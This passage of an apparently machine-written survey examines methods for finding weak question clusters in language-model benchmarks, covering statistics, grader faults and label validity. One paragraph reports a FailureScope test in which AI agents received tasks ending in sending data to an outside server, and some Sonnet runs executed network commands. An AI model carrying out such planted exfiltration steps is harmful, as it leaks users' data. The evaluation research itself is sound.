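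| Date arithmetic | 63% | 59% | 13 | 9 | 0.52 | Y |
| Reading tables | 88% | 90% | 5 | 7 | 0.77 | Neither |

Both models score 65% overall and have three weak clusters, but only one cluster is weak for both. Their scores differ widely in contract law and unit conversion, which can't be seen from the equal counts. In probability and date arithmetic, the models fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, but they may not really differ, because their scores are only four points apart and the test shows no clear difference.

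A developer could use the table to decide what to do about each cluster. Better training data on contract law might help X, since Y does well there and has similar overall ability. Both models fail in trigonometry, so switching between them won't help, and the questions are worth checking for errors.

### Two near-ties between frontier models

Chen and colleagues score all their models on the same questions and in the same TIDE tree, which removes most of the problems with separate trees. They highlight two comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by one point overall but by 19.1 points on reasoning about anatomical structures. On DROP, which tests numerical reasoning about passages, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ by 0.7 points overall. GPT-5.4 is better at extracting the names of people and places but worse at four other skills, including counting touchdowns and basic arithmetic.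 The largest drop, 41.2 points, is on computation with large numbers.

Such a large drop would matter to anyone upgrading from one version to the next, but the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the clusters, which the paper doesn't report. The anatomy scores are consistent with a cluster of 21 questions, on which Opus would have gotten four more right than GPT-5.4. The 41.2-point gap on large numbers could come from as few as 17 questions, with a difference of seven correct answers. The clusters could also be larger, such as 105 questions for anatomy and 102 for large numbers.

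TIDE usually requires at least 100 questions per cluster, but that minimum can't have applied to every tree, so it doesn't settle the matter. A tree that compares two models on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, has 31 final clusters, about twice as many as the minimum would allow.

The next table shows how much cluster size matters. The paper doesn't report how often the models disagreed, so the table gives the splits most and least favorable to a real difference for the small clusters. It gives only the least favorable split for an anatomy cluster of 105 questions. The intervals use a standard method for paired results, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction.

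| Contrast | Questions | Disagreements | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 21 | 4 to 0 | 0.13 | −2 to 37 points |
| Anatomy | 21 | 8 to 4 | 0.39 | −14 to 48 points |
| Anatomy | 105 | 40 to 20 | 0.01 | 5 to 33 points |
| Large numbers | 17 | 7 to 0 | 0.016 | 11 to 63 points |
| Large numbers | 17 | 12 to 5 | 0.14 | −5 to 79 points |

With 21 questions, the anatomy gap could easily be luck, even if every disagreement favored Opus, but with 105 it would be fairly strong evidence regardless of how the disagreements split. The drop on large numbers is more convincing at the smaller size, but only if nearly all the disagreements favored the same model.

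Given the overall scores, a large cluster is less likely in the second case. A drop of 41.2 points on 102 of 1,500 questions would lower GPT-5.4's overall score by 2.8 points, so gains on other questions would have had to offset at least 2.1 of those points. That is possible, but Chen and colleagues list only two skills on which GPT-5.4 improved, and one of those gains was 12.5 points. If the cluster had 17 questions, the same drop would lower the overall score by less than half a point.

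### Why the largest gap is too large

These p-values are also not adjusted for the number of contrasts examined. Chen and colleagues highlight the largest gap in each tree, and the largest of many noisy gaps is usually an overestimate.

Suppose two models are equally good at everything and disagree on a fifth of the questions, and a tree has 31 clusters of 20 questions. The gap in each cluster then varies around zero with a standard deviation of

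√(0.2 / 20) = 0.10

or ten points. Most of the gaps will be small, but the largest of the 31 will average about 23 points. If the models disagree on only a tenth of the questions, it will still average about 17. A gap of 19.1 points is therefore roughly what one might find between two equally good models, if the clusters are this small.

The 41.2-point gap is harder to explain this way. But if a tree has 31 independent clusters, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.016 by luck could be as high as 39%. A correction for 31 tests would require a p-value below 0.0016.

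TIDE may add to the problem, because it favors splits that widen the differences between models. If the highlighted gaps come from the same questions used to choose the splits, they will be too large on average, even if they weren't picked for being the largest. Chen and colleagues set aside half of each benchmark but don't say which half these gaps come from. Finding the largest gap on one half and measuring it again on the other would remove both biases.

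Running the same model twice would be another check, because the models answered with default settings, which allow their answers to change between runs. If the largest gap between two runs of GPT-5.4 were 20 points, a 19-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus would be little evidence that the models differ.

The bias also affects TIDE's test of whether the gap between the best and worst of several models is larger in a cluster than overall. If five models each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best and worst scores will differ by about 21 points on average in a cluster of 20 questions, but by only 2.4 points on 1,500 questions. Small clusters therefore tend to seem unusually good at separating the models, and a test has to allow for this.

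Chen and colleagues also compare Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3.2 and report that the biggest cluster gap is larger than the overall gap by 117% on MMLU-Pro and 684% on BBQ, the test of social bias. But the biggest cluster gaps are almost the same in points, at about 25 on MMLU-Pro and 25.6 on BBQ. The percentages differ because the models are 11.6 points apart overall on MMLU-Pro and only 3.3 points apart on BBQ. The same cluster gap gives a larger percentage when the overall scores are closer, so the gap in points is a better guide.

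Gaps in the same direction across several clusters are more convincing than one extreme gap. The BBH tree first divides multiple-choice questions by the number of entities they involve, which spreads questions about recommending films over three branches. The gaps between the two models in the clusters containing these questions are 57.6, 66.7 and 100 points. The paper doesn't report which model leads in each cluster, but if it is always the same one, the other probably has a real problem with these questions. In that case, a researcher counting clusters would count the same difference three times.

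### Predicting a new model's weak clusters

If models tend to share weaknesses, clusters built from existing models should help find the weaknesses of a new one. *FailureScope* tests this with a leave-one-model-out design. For each of its 18 models, it rebuilds the clusters from the pass/fail records of the other 17 and uses them to look for weaknesses in the model left out. This keeps a model's own failures from shaping the clusters it is tested on.

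The first experiment asks how many questions a new model must answer before a researcher can rank the clusters from its weakest to its strongest. The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the estimated ranking with the one from all the questions:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0. *FailureScope* compares several ways of choosing the questions, three of which are in this table:

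| Questions | At random | Spread over benchmarks | Spread over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

With 50 questions spread over the clusters, τ is 0.81, so about 90% of pairs of clusters are in the right order. With 50 random questions, τ is 0.34, or about 67% of pairs. This is the paper's main result, and it would be useful to a developer who can run only a small test. But spreading the 50 questions over the six benchmarks gives 0.64 without any clustering. With 100 questions, spreading them over the benchmarks does slightly better than spreading them over the clusters.

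It is also odd that the ranking gets worse when the number of questions doubles from 50 to 100. The minimum number of questions per cluster may explain this. *FailureScope* says its method takes at least three questions from every cluster, which would require 75 questions for 25 clusters. The earlier version, with 15 clusters, needs only 45, so 50 would be enough. According to an appendix, fewer than three questions are too few to estimate a cluster's failure rate. The jump may therefore occur at 50 because that is the first sample size at which every cluster has an estimate.

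Another result in the appendix fits this explanation. When the researcher divided the questions equally among the clusters, τ was 0.00 with 25 questions and 0.88 with 50. A gradual improvement from more data would not normally produce such a jump. The main benefit of the clusters may be that they guarantee coverage, which any sensible set of categories could also provide. Comparing the clusters with random groups of the same sizes would help settle this.

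The second experiment in *FailureScope* tests how well other models' results predict a model's weak clusters, meaning those it fails more than half the time. Success is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen weak cluster gets a higher predicted failure rate than a randomly chosen cluster that is not weak. Guessing gives 0.5. Using the results of the most similar model gives 0.88, averaging the five most similar gives 0.84, and a majority vote of all the models gives 0.74. The most similar model predicts better than the majority vote, which suggests that some models share strengths and weaknesses that others don't.

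However, the grading problem in the MMLU and Python questions probably makes this prediction look easier than it is. The six models that *FailureScope* ran itself apparently failed nearly all the questions in several of these clusters. If a faulty grader caused this, the results from any of the six would predict the others' "weak" clusters almost perfectly. Predictions from the five most similar models did indeed have AUCs between 0.947 and 1.00 for these six. For Yi-34B, whose results came from a public leaderboard, the AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

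*FailureScope* suggests that a developer could use the most similar model to anticipate a new model's weaknesses without testing the new model. But finding the most similar model requires some of the new model's test results. The paper also doesn't specify whether the similarity calculation excludes the cluster whose failure rate is being predicted. If it includes that cluster, the prediction is partly based on the result it is meant to predict.

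The method is more likely to work for a model similar to those already in the set than for a much stronger one. *FailureScope* does not claim that clusters built from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would suit GPT-5-class models.

### Whether related models fail on the same questions

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so we might expect them to share weaknesses too. If they do, switching to another model from the same developer is unlikely to improve results on the clusters where the first model does poorly.

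*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. Its method searches 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that a model doesn't know. GPT-4o writes questions about a batch of paragraphs, the model answers them, and the method looks for new paragraphs similar to the ones the model did badly on. After 20 rounds, each model has its own set of difficult questions. Seven models then answered one another's sets, and the researchers calculated how strongly each model's results on a set correlated with those of the model the set came from.

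On GPT-4o's set, the correlation between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o was 0.917, far higher than for any other pair. Song and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini may have learned to imitate GPT-4o. But on GPT-4o mini's set, the correlation between the same two models was only 0.423, lower than for most unrelated pairs.

They conclude that models from similar families have higher correlations, but this depends heavily on one correlation of 0.917 between two OpenAI models. There are six correlations among the three OpenAI models in the study, because each pair has two. The other five average 0.465, close to the average of about 0.47 between unrelated models, so they show no sign of a family effect. The only other hint of one comes from Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own R1 model. Their correlations were 0.576 and 0.524, both above average.

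The asymmetry could partly come from the sets. On GPT-4o's set, the two models were about equally accurate, at 60.3% for GPT-4o and 58.6% for GPT-4o mini. On GPT-4o mini's set, GPT-4o scored 71.9% and GPT-4o mini 60.3%. The larger model knew many facts that the smaller one lacked, which lowers the correlation. This is a good reason to compare models on questions that neither helped to select.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, cover many more models but group errors rather than questions. They sampled about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets and had a language model identify the first major error in each. They sorted these errors into 17 types, such as computation errors and inappropriate refusals. The most common type, at 15.6%, was leaving out something the question required.

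Error types can show differences between models that topic clusters don't. Among the models compared on one group of benchmarks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite left out required content most often but made the fewest formatting errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to logical errors, and Mixtral 8x22B to computation errors.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report that model families have distinct error patterns, but their examples compare individual models. With only one model from each developer, we can't tell whether a pattern belongs to the family or just to that model. When they compared two models from the same family, Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash. To test for a family effect, a researcher would need to compare several models from each family and check whether they resemble each other more than they resemble equally capable models from other developers.

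The error labels are also uncertain. When the researchers reworded the instructions and checked 100 pairs of labels by hand, the two labels named different errors in a quarter of the pairs. This may not matter much for a total over thousands of answers, but it could easily distort a comparison of two models within one cluster.

### Adjusting for overall ability

The unrelated models in Song and colleagues' study still had correlations of almost 0.5. One likely reason is that some questions are harder than others for every model. A strong model will also usually beat a weak one in most clusters, even if the weak model has no particular problem with any of them. To find such a problem, a researcher has to check whether the model does worse in a cluster than expected from its overall ability and the difficulty of the questions.

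Item response theory, which test designers use for exams, provides such a prediction. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a number for each question that reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

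Exam designers also check whether a question is unfair to some group of people. They compare people from different groups who have the same overall ability, and if their chances on the question differ, it has differential item functioning. The same idea works for models and clusters. It adds a term δ for each model in each cluster:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b + δ))

A δ of zero means the model does as well in the cluster as its ability predicts, and a negative δ means it has a particular weakness there.

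In this invented example, model X has an ability of 2 and model Y an ability of 1, and all the questions in a cluster are equally difficult:

| Cluster | Difficulty | X predicted | X actual | Y predicted | Y actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | −1 | 95% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Trigonometry | 0 | 88% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Contract law | 1 | 73% | 73% | 50% | 50% |

With a cut-off of 60%, the only weak cluster is contract law for model Y. Y's score there is low because the questions are hard and Y is the weaker model, but it is exactly what Y's ability predicts. Model X has a particular weakness in trigonometry, where it scores 70%, which is 18 points below its prediction (δ is about −1.15). A fixed cut-off misses this weakness because 70% is above 60%, and a direct comparison misses it because X is only three points behind Y.

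The predicted gap between the models also changes with difficulty. It is 7 points for fractions, 15 for trigonometry and 23 for contract law, although the difference in ability is the same in all three. TIDE could therefore flag contract law as a cluster that separates these models unusually well only because its questions are harder.

For two models, there is a way to make the adjustment without estimating the difficulty of any question. Under the simple formula, when exactly one of the models is right, the chance that it is X is

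1 / (1 + e^−(θ_X − θ_Y))

The difficulty cancels out, so X should win about the same share of disagreements in every cluster. Suppose X wins 75% of the disagreements outside a cluster but only 9 of 20 inside it. The ordinary paired test compares 9 with 11 and shows no significant difference (p = 0.82). But if X's usual 75% applied in this cluster, the chance of it winning nine or fewer would be 0.4%. This suggests that X is unusually weak in this cluster or that Y is unusually strong.

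Telling those apart requires comparing more models. If X also does worse than predicted against five others, the problem is probably with X. But the difficulty of each question is hard to estimate with only a few models, since five models give just five results per question. A researcher would do better to estimate an average difficulty for each cluster. The adjusted tests need a correction for the number of clusters, just as the unadjusted ones do.

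The adjustment assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which may not be true. Suppose half of a benchmark is mathematics and a developer trains a model heavily on mathematics. The model's estimated ability rises, so its law scores fall below the prediction. Law would then look like a weakness even though the model is as good at it as before. As with shrinkage, a cluster tree partly solves the problem, because a researcher can compare the model's score on contract law with its results in the rest of law.

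The difficulty term also hides any weakness that all the models share. If every model in the study fails at trigonometry, the trigonometry questions count as hard, and no model appears particularly weak at them. The adjusted result therefore suits a developer trying to work out what went wrong in one model's training, but not a school choosing a mathematics tutor.

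## Whether the weak clusters are real

Suppose a model scores 75% on a benchmark but only 45% on a cluster of 20 trigonometry questions. The model may be bad at trigonometry, or it may have been unlucky with those 20 questions. Some of the answer keys may be wrong. Or the model may have trouble only with one kind of trigonometry question that happens to fill this cluster. Researchers have tested for each of these possibilities, though rarely for all of them on the same cluster.

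### New questions from the same cluster

The simplest check is to test the model on new trigonometry questions. It will probably score above 45% on them even if the weakness is real, because clusters chosen for their low scores tend to be ones where chance also lowered the score.

The shrinkage formula described earlier estimates how much higher accuracy on new questions will be than the cluster's observed accuracy. If the clusters' true accuracies vary around 75% with a standard deviation of ten points, the best guess for new questions is 59% when the cluster has 20 questions. With 100 questions and the same observed accuracy, it would be 50%.

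The trigonometry cluster is therefore probably a weakness, but about half as severe as it looked. If the true accuracy is 59%, the score on a second set of 20 questions will be significantly below 75% only about 44% of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the weakness isn't real.

Zeng and colleagues set aside questions from four benchmarks before building EvalTree's trees, including 1,000 of the 5,000 MATH problems they used. Accuracy on the held-out questions that landed in weak clusters generally stayed below the cut-off τ and fell as τ fell. This supports the weak clusters as a group, but there are too few held-out questions to confirm each cluster individually. A cluster with 20 of the 4,000 problems in the MATH tree would receive only about five of the 1,000 held-out ones.

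They also ran college mathematics problems through the MATH tree, and two other sets of chatbot requests through a tree built from WildChat. Lower cut-offs again generally picked out questions on which the models did worse. This is stronger evidence than results from a random split of one benchmark, because a quirk of how one team wrote or graded its questions is less likely to carry over to another collection.

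### TIDE's comparison of five methods

Chen and colleagues compared TIDE with four other methods, using five models and four benchmarks. Each method found weak groups in 1,500 questions from a benchmark, and the researchers checked the groups on 1,500 others. In one of the methods, TextDiff, a language model lists likely weaknesses based on samples of failed and solved questions.

The comparison has two measures. Rank agreement is the correlation between the order of the weak groups, from worst to best, on the two halves. The accuracy drop is how far the model's accuracy in the weak groups falls below its overall accuracy. The table gives averages of the published results, leaving out the few that are undefined:

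| Method | Rank agreement, all benchmarks | Drop, all benchmarks | Rank agreement, MMLU-Pro | Drop, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 0.89 | 12.9 points | 0.86 | 5.2 points |
| EvalTree | 0.39 | 5.9 | 0.37 | 6.5 |
| TextDiff | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| QualEval | 0.28 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| SkillVerse | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 2.2 |

TIDE had the largest drop in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, EvalTree's rank agreement was 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.21 for GPT-5.4 and 0.35 for Grok 4.20, but 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that EvalTree's weak clusters on MMLU-Pro fit the questions used to find them but do not carry over to new ones.

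That conclusion is doubtful because of how they ranked EvalTree's clusters. They ranked the clusters from TextDiff and QualEval by accuracy on the first half of the questions, and those from SkillVerse by its own proficiency scores. For EvalTree, they used the order in which its algorithm extracted the clusters. The algorithm works through the tree branch by branch and does not sort the clusters by weakness, so a list of entirely real weaknesses could get a rank agreement of zero. Sorting EvalTree's clusters by their accuracy on the first half would have been a fairer test.

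The drops on MMLU-Pro also don't fit the conclusion. The paper treats a result as undefined when no test questions match a weak group, which suggests that it measured the drops on the held-out half. If so, EvalTree's clusters stayed weak on new questions, regardless of their order. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 12 points below its average in those clusters, compared with 1.4 points below in TIDE's.

Rank agreement is also noisy when a method reports only a few clusters. If the order is random, the correlation is 0.8 or higher one time in six with four clusters and one time in 15 with five. This could explain some of the extreme results, such as EvalTree's −0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6 on BBH. Luck can't explain TIDE's results as a whole, since its agreement was at least 0.70 in all 20 combinations. But groups of 100 questions have much steadier averages than clusters of five questions, so TIDE would have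 an advantage on this measure even if both methods found equally real weaknesses. The drop is better evidence, because TIDE's rank agreement was high even with randomly chosen splits.

Chen and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, using the same language model for every method. This removes one source of unfairness, but choices like the ranking rule can still favor the new method. A comparison by a team with no method of its own would be more convincing.

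The paper also sorts MMLU-Pro questions with a tree built on MMLU, and MMLU questions with a tree built on MMLU-Pro. For every model, the weak group scored below the overall average on the new benchmark, by 1.6 to 11.7 points. The paper's wording doesn't make clear which benchmark was used to choose the weak group. If it was the first, the result shows that the weakness carried over. If it was the second, a below-average score was almost guaranteed, because the lowest of several group averages is always at or below the overall average.

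### Weaknesses planted in advance

Held-out questions can show that a reported weakness is real, but not which weaknesses a method missed. For that, a researcher needs a model whose weaknesses are already known. Zeng and colleagues simulated one, using the ten planted weaknesses described earlier, and scored each method by F1:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision, as before, is the share of problems under the reported weaknesses that involve a planted one, and recall is the share of problems with a planted weakness that the report covers. F1 is high only if both are high. When each method reported ten weaknesses on MATH, the results were:

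| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 35% | 100% | 0.52 |

The researchers also tried milder weaknesses, which multiplied the simulated model's chance of solving a problem by 0.4 or 0.5 instead of 0.2. They then repeated the exercise on WildChat with ten other weaknesses, such as planning events. For most list lengths from one to 20, EvalTree's F1 was higher than the best score either rival reached at any length. This was also true when they measured the overlap on a separate set of problems.

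The test suits EvalTree because every planted weakness is a skill, and GPT-4o mini both decided which problems require that skill and writes the skill phrases that EvalTree clusters. A weakness that cuts across skills, such as failing whenever a problem has irrelevant details, would be harder for EvalTree to find, but the test contains none.

F1 also doesn't penalize repetition, so a list can score well and still overstate the number of weaknesses. Four of EvalTree's ten reported weaknesses concern prime factors and divisors, but only two of the planted ones do.

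The same simulation could measure false alarms. If a simulated model had a 70% chance of solving each problem, any weakness a method reported would be false, and a researcher could count the false reports at each cut-off. Zeng and colleagues do not report such a run. It would take very little work, because the tree could stay the same.

### Training on the reported weaknesses

If a reported weakness is real, training on data aimed at it should help. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 training examples for each of several strategies. For the generic strategy, they asked for problems that test general mathematical reasoning, or general coding with data science libraries. For each example in the targeted strategies, they picked a reported weakness at random. They then trained a small open model on each set, with five random seeds per strategy, and tested it on held-out questions.

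| | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B |
| Held-out questions | 1,000 | 400 |
| Weaknesses EvalTree reported | 9 | 5 |
| Accuracy before training | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| Accuracy after targeted training | 52.4% | 36.9% |
| Standard error over five seeds | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

On both benchmarks, data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found gave the best result, ahead of generic data and data aimed at the weaknesses found by TextDiff and QualEval. On MATH, the gain was 3.7 points, compared with about 1.5 for generic data, which is the 2.5-fold advantage mentioned earlier. The EvalTree data even did slightly better than problems taken directly from the benchmark.

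These are useful gains from so few examples, but they amount to about 37 more correct answers out of 1,000, compared with 15 for generic data. Every run used the same test problems, so the standard errors cover variation between training runs but not the choice of problems. The lead over generic data might be somewhat smaller or larger on another thousand problems.

The gain could also come from the targeted strategy's more detailed and varied instructions, which may produce better training data even if the skills they name are not weaknesses. The generic strategy used the same broad instruction for all 128 examples, while the targeted one spread them over nine detailed descriptions.

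The DS-1000 result makes this explanation more plausible. EvalTree's cut-off was 40%, but the model's overall accuracy was only 29.2%, so an average part of the benchmark would have been below the cut-off. The five reported weaknesses may have covered most of the benchmark. In that case, the training data was more divided among the benchmark's main topics than aimed at the model's worst areas.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by training on examples aimed at nine clusters chosen at random from the same tree. If the weak clusters are real and the targeted data addresses them, targeted training should improve the model more than this control does, and most of the extra improvement should be in the weak clusters. Checking this requires scores for each cluster, because the overall score doesn't show where the model improved.

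### When the grading is at fault

Testing on held-out questions won't reveal a flaw in the evaluation. If the grader marks correct answers to one kind of question as wrong, it will do the same for held-out questions of that kind, and the cluster will still look weak.

Zeng and colleagues built a tree of clusters from 44,230 requests in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They used the votes to rank 64 models in each cluster. In a cluster labeled "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, which are much weaker models.

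An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the cluster's requests as toxic, compared with 4.7% of all requests in the data. GPT-4 and Claude tended to refuse these requests, and voters tended to prefer a model that complied. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time in this cluster, compared with 51% across the whole site. If a developer had treated GPT-4's low ranking in this cluster as a weakness and trained it to win more votes there, it would have become more likely to write toxic text.

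The 87% figure may rest on few votes. It fits 33 out of 38, though the true counts could be multiples of these. Even with 38 votes, the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 94%, well above the rate for the whole site. It is less certain that refusals explain the entire ranking, because the filter flagged only about 20% of the requests. The filter misses some toxic text, so the share of toxic requests is probably above 20%. Ranking the models again without the flagged requests would show how much of GPT-4's deficit remained.

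*FailureScope* reports two other faults of this kind. In its study of conversations, GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the attempts in a cluster of 21 tasks, nearly all of them at the shortest conversation length. The other four models, including the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, failed none. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's failures to the software that ran the test rather than the model.

The second fault involved a language model acting as judge. In 630 test runs, an AI agent received a programming task whose last step would send data to an outside server. For one type of attack, the judge reported success in all 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 73% of the runs with GPT-5.4. Logs showed that neither model had sent anything, because the agents had described the harmful script without running it.

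A faulty judge can hide a weak cluster as well as create one. For another type of attack, the judge counted no successes against Sonnet, but the logs show that Sonnet ran network commands in nine of the 30 runs, which suggests that those attacks worked. *FailureScope* nevertheless emphasizes Sonnet's refusals in this group.

### Faulty questions that gather in one cluster

Bad questions that barely change a benchmark's overall score can greatly change a cluster's score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions in a cluster of 20, and five of them have wrong answer keys. About four of the model's correct answers would be marked wrong. This would lower its score by 0.4 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, but by 20 points in the cluster.

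*Fantastic Bugs* (2025), from the Stanford AI Lab, describes three types of faulty question: those that are ambiguous, those with the wrong answer key, and those whose grader rejects correct answers, for example by accepting "4" but not "$4.00". It reports that about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of grade school mathematics problems, were invalid as graded, nearly all because of the grader. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the corrections and second afterward.

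The dollar sign example shows how such faults could gather in one cluster. Problems about prices would tend to be grouped together, and a model that writes "$4.00" would fail many of them, so the cluster would look like a weakness in consumer arithmetic.

The researchers found faulty questions concentrated in ThaiExam, a benchmark built from Thai examinations. Many questions in one section on logical reasoning depended on cultural norms and had no single correct answer. Scanning errors also changed some questions, because the Thai numerals for three and seven look alike. Faults like these could be concentrated in any cluster that draws heavily on one source.

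If a question is sound, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should usually do better on it too. Their method flags questions that break this pattern, and experts then review them. On the benchmark where the method worked best, out of nine, experts confirmed that 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty.

This check is convenient because it uses results that researchers already have. But a real weakness can produce the same pattern. If a strong model is bad at contract law, weaker models may beat it on contract law questions, and the method could flag those questions even though they are sound. Someone still has to read the flagged questions to see whether they are faulty.

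### When the label covers more than the cluster

A cluster's label can make a weakness seem much broader than it is, because the label may fit many questions that the cluster leaves out. This matters because developers usually act on the label, not the cluster. Suppose the label "unit conversion" fits 100 questions in a benchmark, but the cluster contains only 30 of them. The model gets 12 of those 30 right, or 40%. The other 70 are in clusters about physics, cooking and travel, and the model gets 56 of them right, or 80%. Its accuracy on all 100 unit conversion questions is therefore 68%.

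In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people draw the wrong conclusion from such groups. They trained an image model to detect objects and used *Domino* and PlaneSpot to find groups of photographs on which it did badly. Fifteen participants with some training in machine learning looked at 20 images from each group and described where they thought the model failed. For comparison, they also described random sets of the model's errors.

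The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on the same type of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| *Domino* | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
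| All | 51% |

Only *Domino* was significantly better than random errors. More surprisingly, coherent groups were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the participant's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the *Domino* and PlaneSpot groups.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. If a model misses 30% of skiers in bright snow, a method can group those failures and leave out the 70% that the model detected. Every image in the group shows a skier in bright snow, but the model may do as well on all such images as it does on others.

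EvalTree should be less prone to this problem because it forms its clusters without using the scores. It could still leave out questions that fit a label, as in the unit conversion example, and then report the low-scoring part. FailureScope and TIDE use the scores to form or choose their groups, so they are closer to the methods in the study. TIDE is partly protected because it writes its descriptions before assigning every question in a node to one of them.

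People also disagreed about what the groups had in common. Three participants saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the *Domino* and PlaneSpot groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. When a language model writes the labels, each group gets only one, which may hide that several others would fit equally well.

### Testing the label instead of the cluster

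The remedy is to collect every question that fits the label, wherever it is in the tree, and score the model on all of them. A keyword search is rarely enough to find them. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, looked for comments about location in a set of hotel reviews. Searching for the word "location" found only 6% of these comments, and searching for a carefully chosen list of words found 65%.

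SemSlicer has a language model read every example and decide whether it belongs to a given group. It was tested on 26 groups whose members were already known, such as comments that mention a particular religion. With the best settings, its average F1 was 0.76. This was accurate enough to find all seven groups on which a classifier did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Sorting 6,000 examples cost less than $10 per group, compared with an estimated $432 to pay people to do it.

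Wrongly included examples still distort the measured accuracy. In one dataset, the classifier's true accuracy on comments about Black people was 75%, but it was 79% on the comments that SemSlicer selected. An error like this could hide a weakness that is mild or affects few questions.

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar check on EvalTree's labels, using GPT-4o mini to pick out the held-out MATH problems that required each reported skill. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 48.7% overall, got only 16.7% of the problems about polynomial equations and their complex roots right, although this could be as few as one problem out of six. It got 46.5% of the problems about numeral systems right, which is too close to its overall score to be much of a weakness. TextDiff did worse with a label about matrices and determinants, as the model got 60% of those problems right.

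Overall, models scored lower on the problems picked out by EvalTree's labels than on those picked out by TextDiff's or QualEval's. The comparison may slightly favor EvalTree, because for each list length it used whichever cut-off gave the lowest accuracy on the held-out problems. EvalTree can probably produce more distinct lists than the other two methods, which each choose from only 20 candidate weaknesses, so it had more chances to get a low result by luck.

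A person can also help find the remaining members of a group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an annotator say whether selected errors belonged to the same group, then used the answers to predict which other errors did. In a test on toxic comments, the best versions of the method were competitive on several groups while using only 2–10% of the membership labels.

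*CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that small groups with a single type of failure are more useful than large ones that contain every example, because a broad group can hide distinct problems that need different remedies. This makes sense for a developer looking for causes, but someone who wants to know how well a model converts units needs all the unit conversion questions.

### Checks for a reported weak cluster

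A reader can ask the following questions about a reported weak cluster. The first two take the least work and may make the others unnecessary.

1. How many separate questions does the cluster contain, and how many clusters did the researchers search to find it? A score of 1 out of 5 means little if it is the worst of 800 clusters.
2. Are the failures real? Reading 20 failed answers next to their answer keys will often expose a bad grader. It is especially worth doing if much weaker models score higher in the cluster.
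3. Does the low score persist on questions that played no part in forming or choosing the cluster? The new score should still be well below the model's average, though probably not as low as the first one.
4. Does the model also do badly on questions outside the cluster that fit the label? If not, the label needs to be narrower.
5. What happens when the suspected cause is absent? If the label blames trigonometry, the model should improve on problems that are equally long and difficult but need no trigonometry.
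6. If someone has trained the model on the weakness, did the score in that cluster rise by more than it did after the same amount of training on a randomly chosen cluster?
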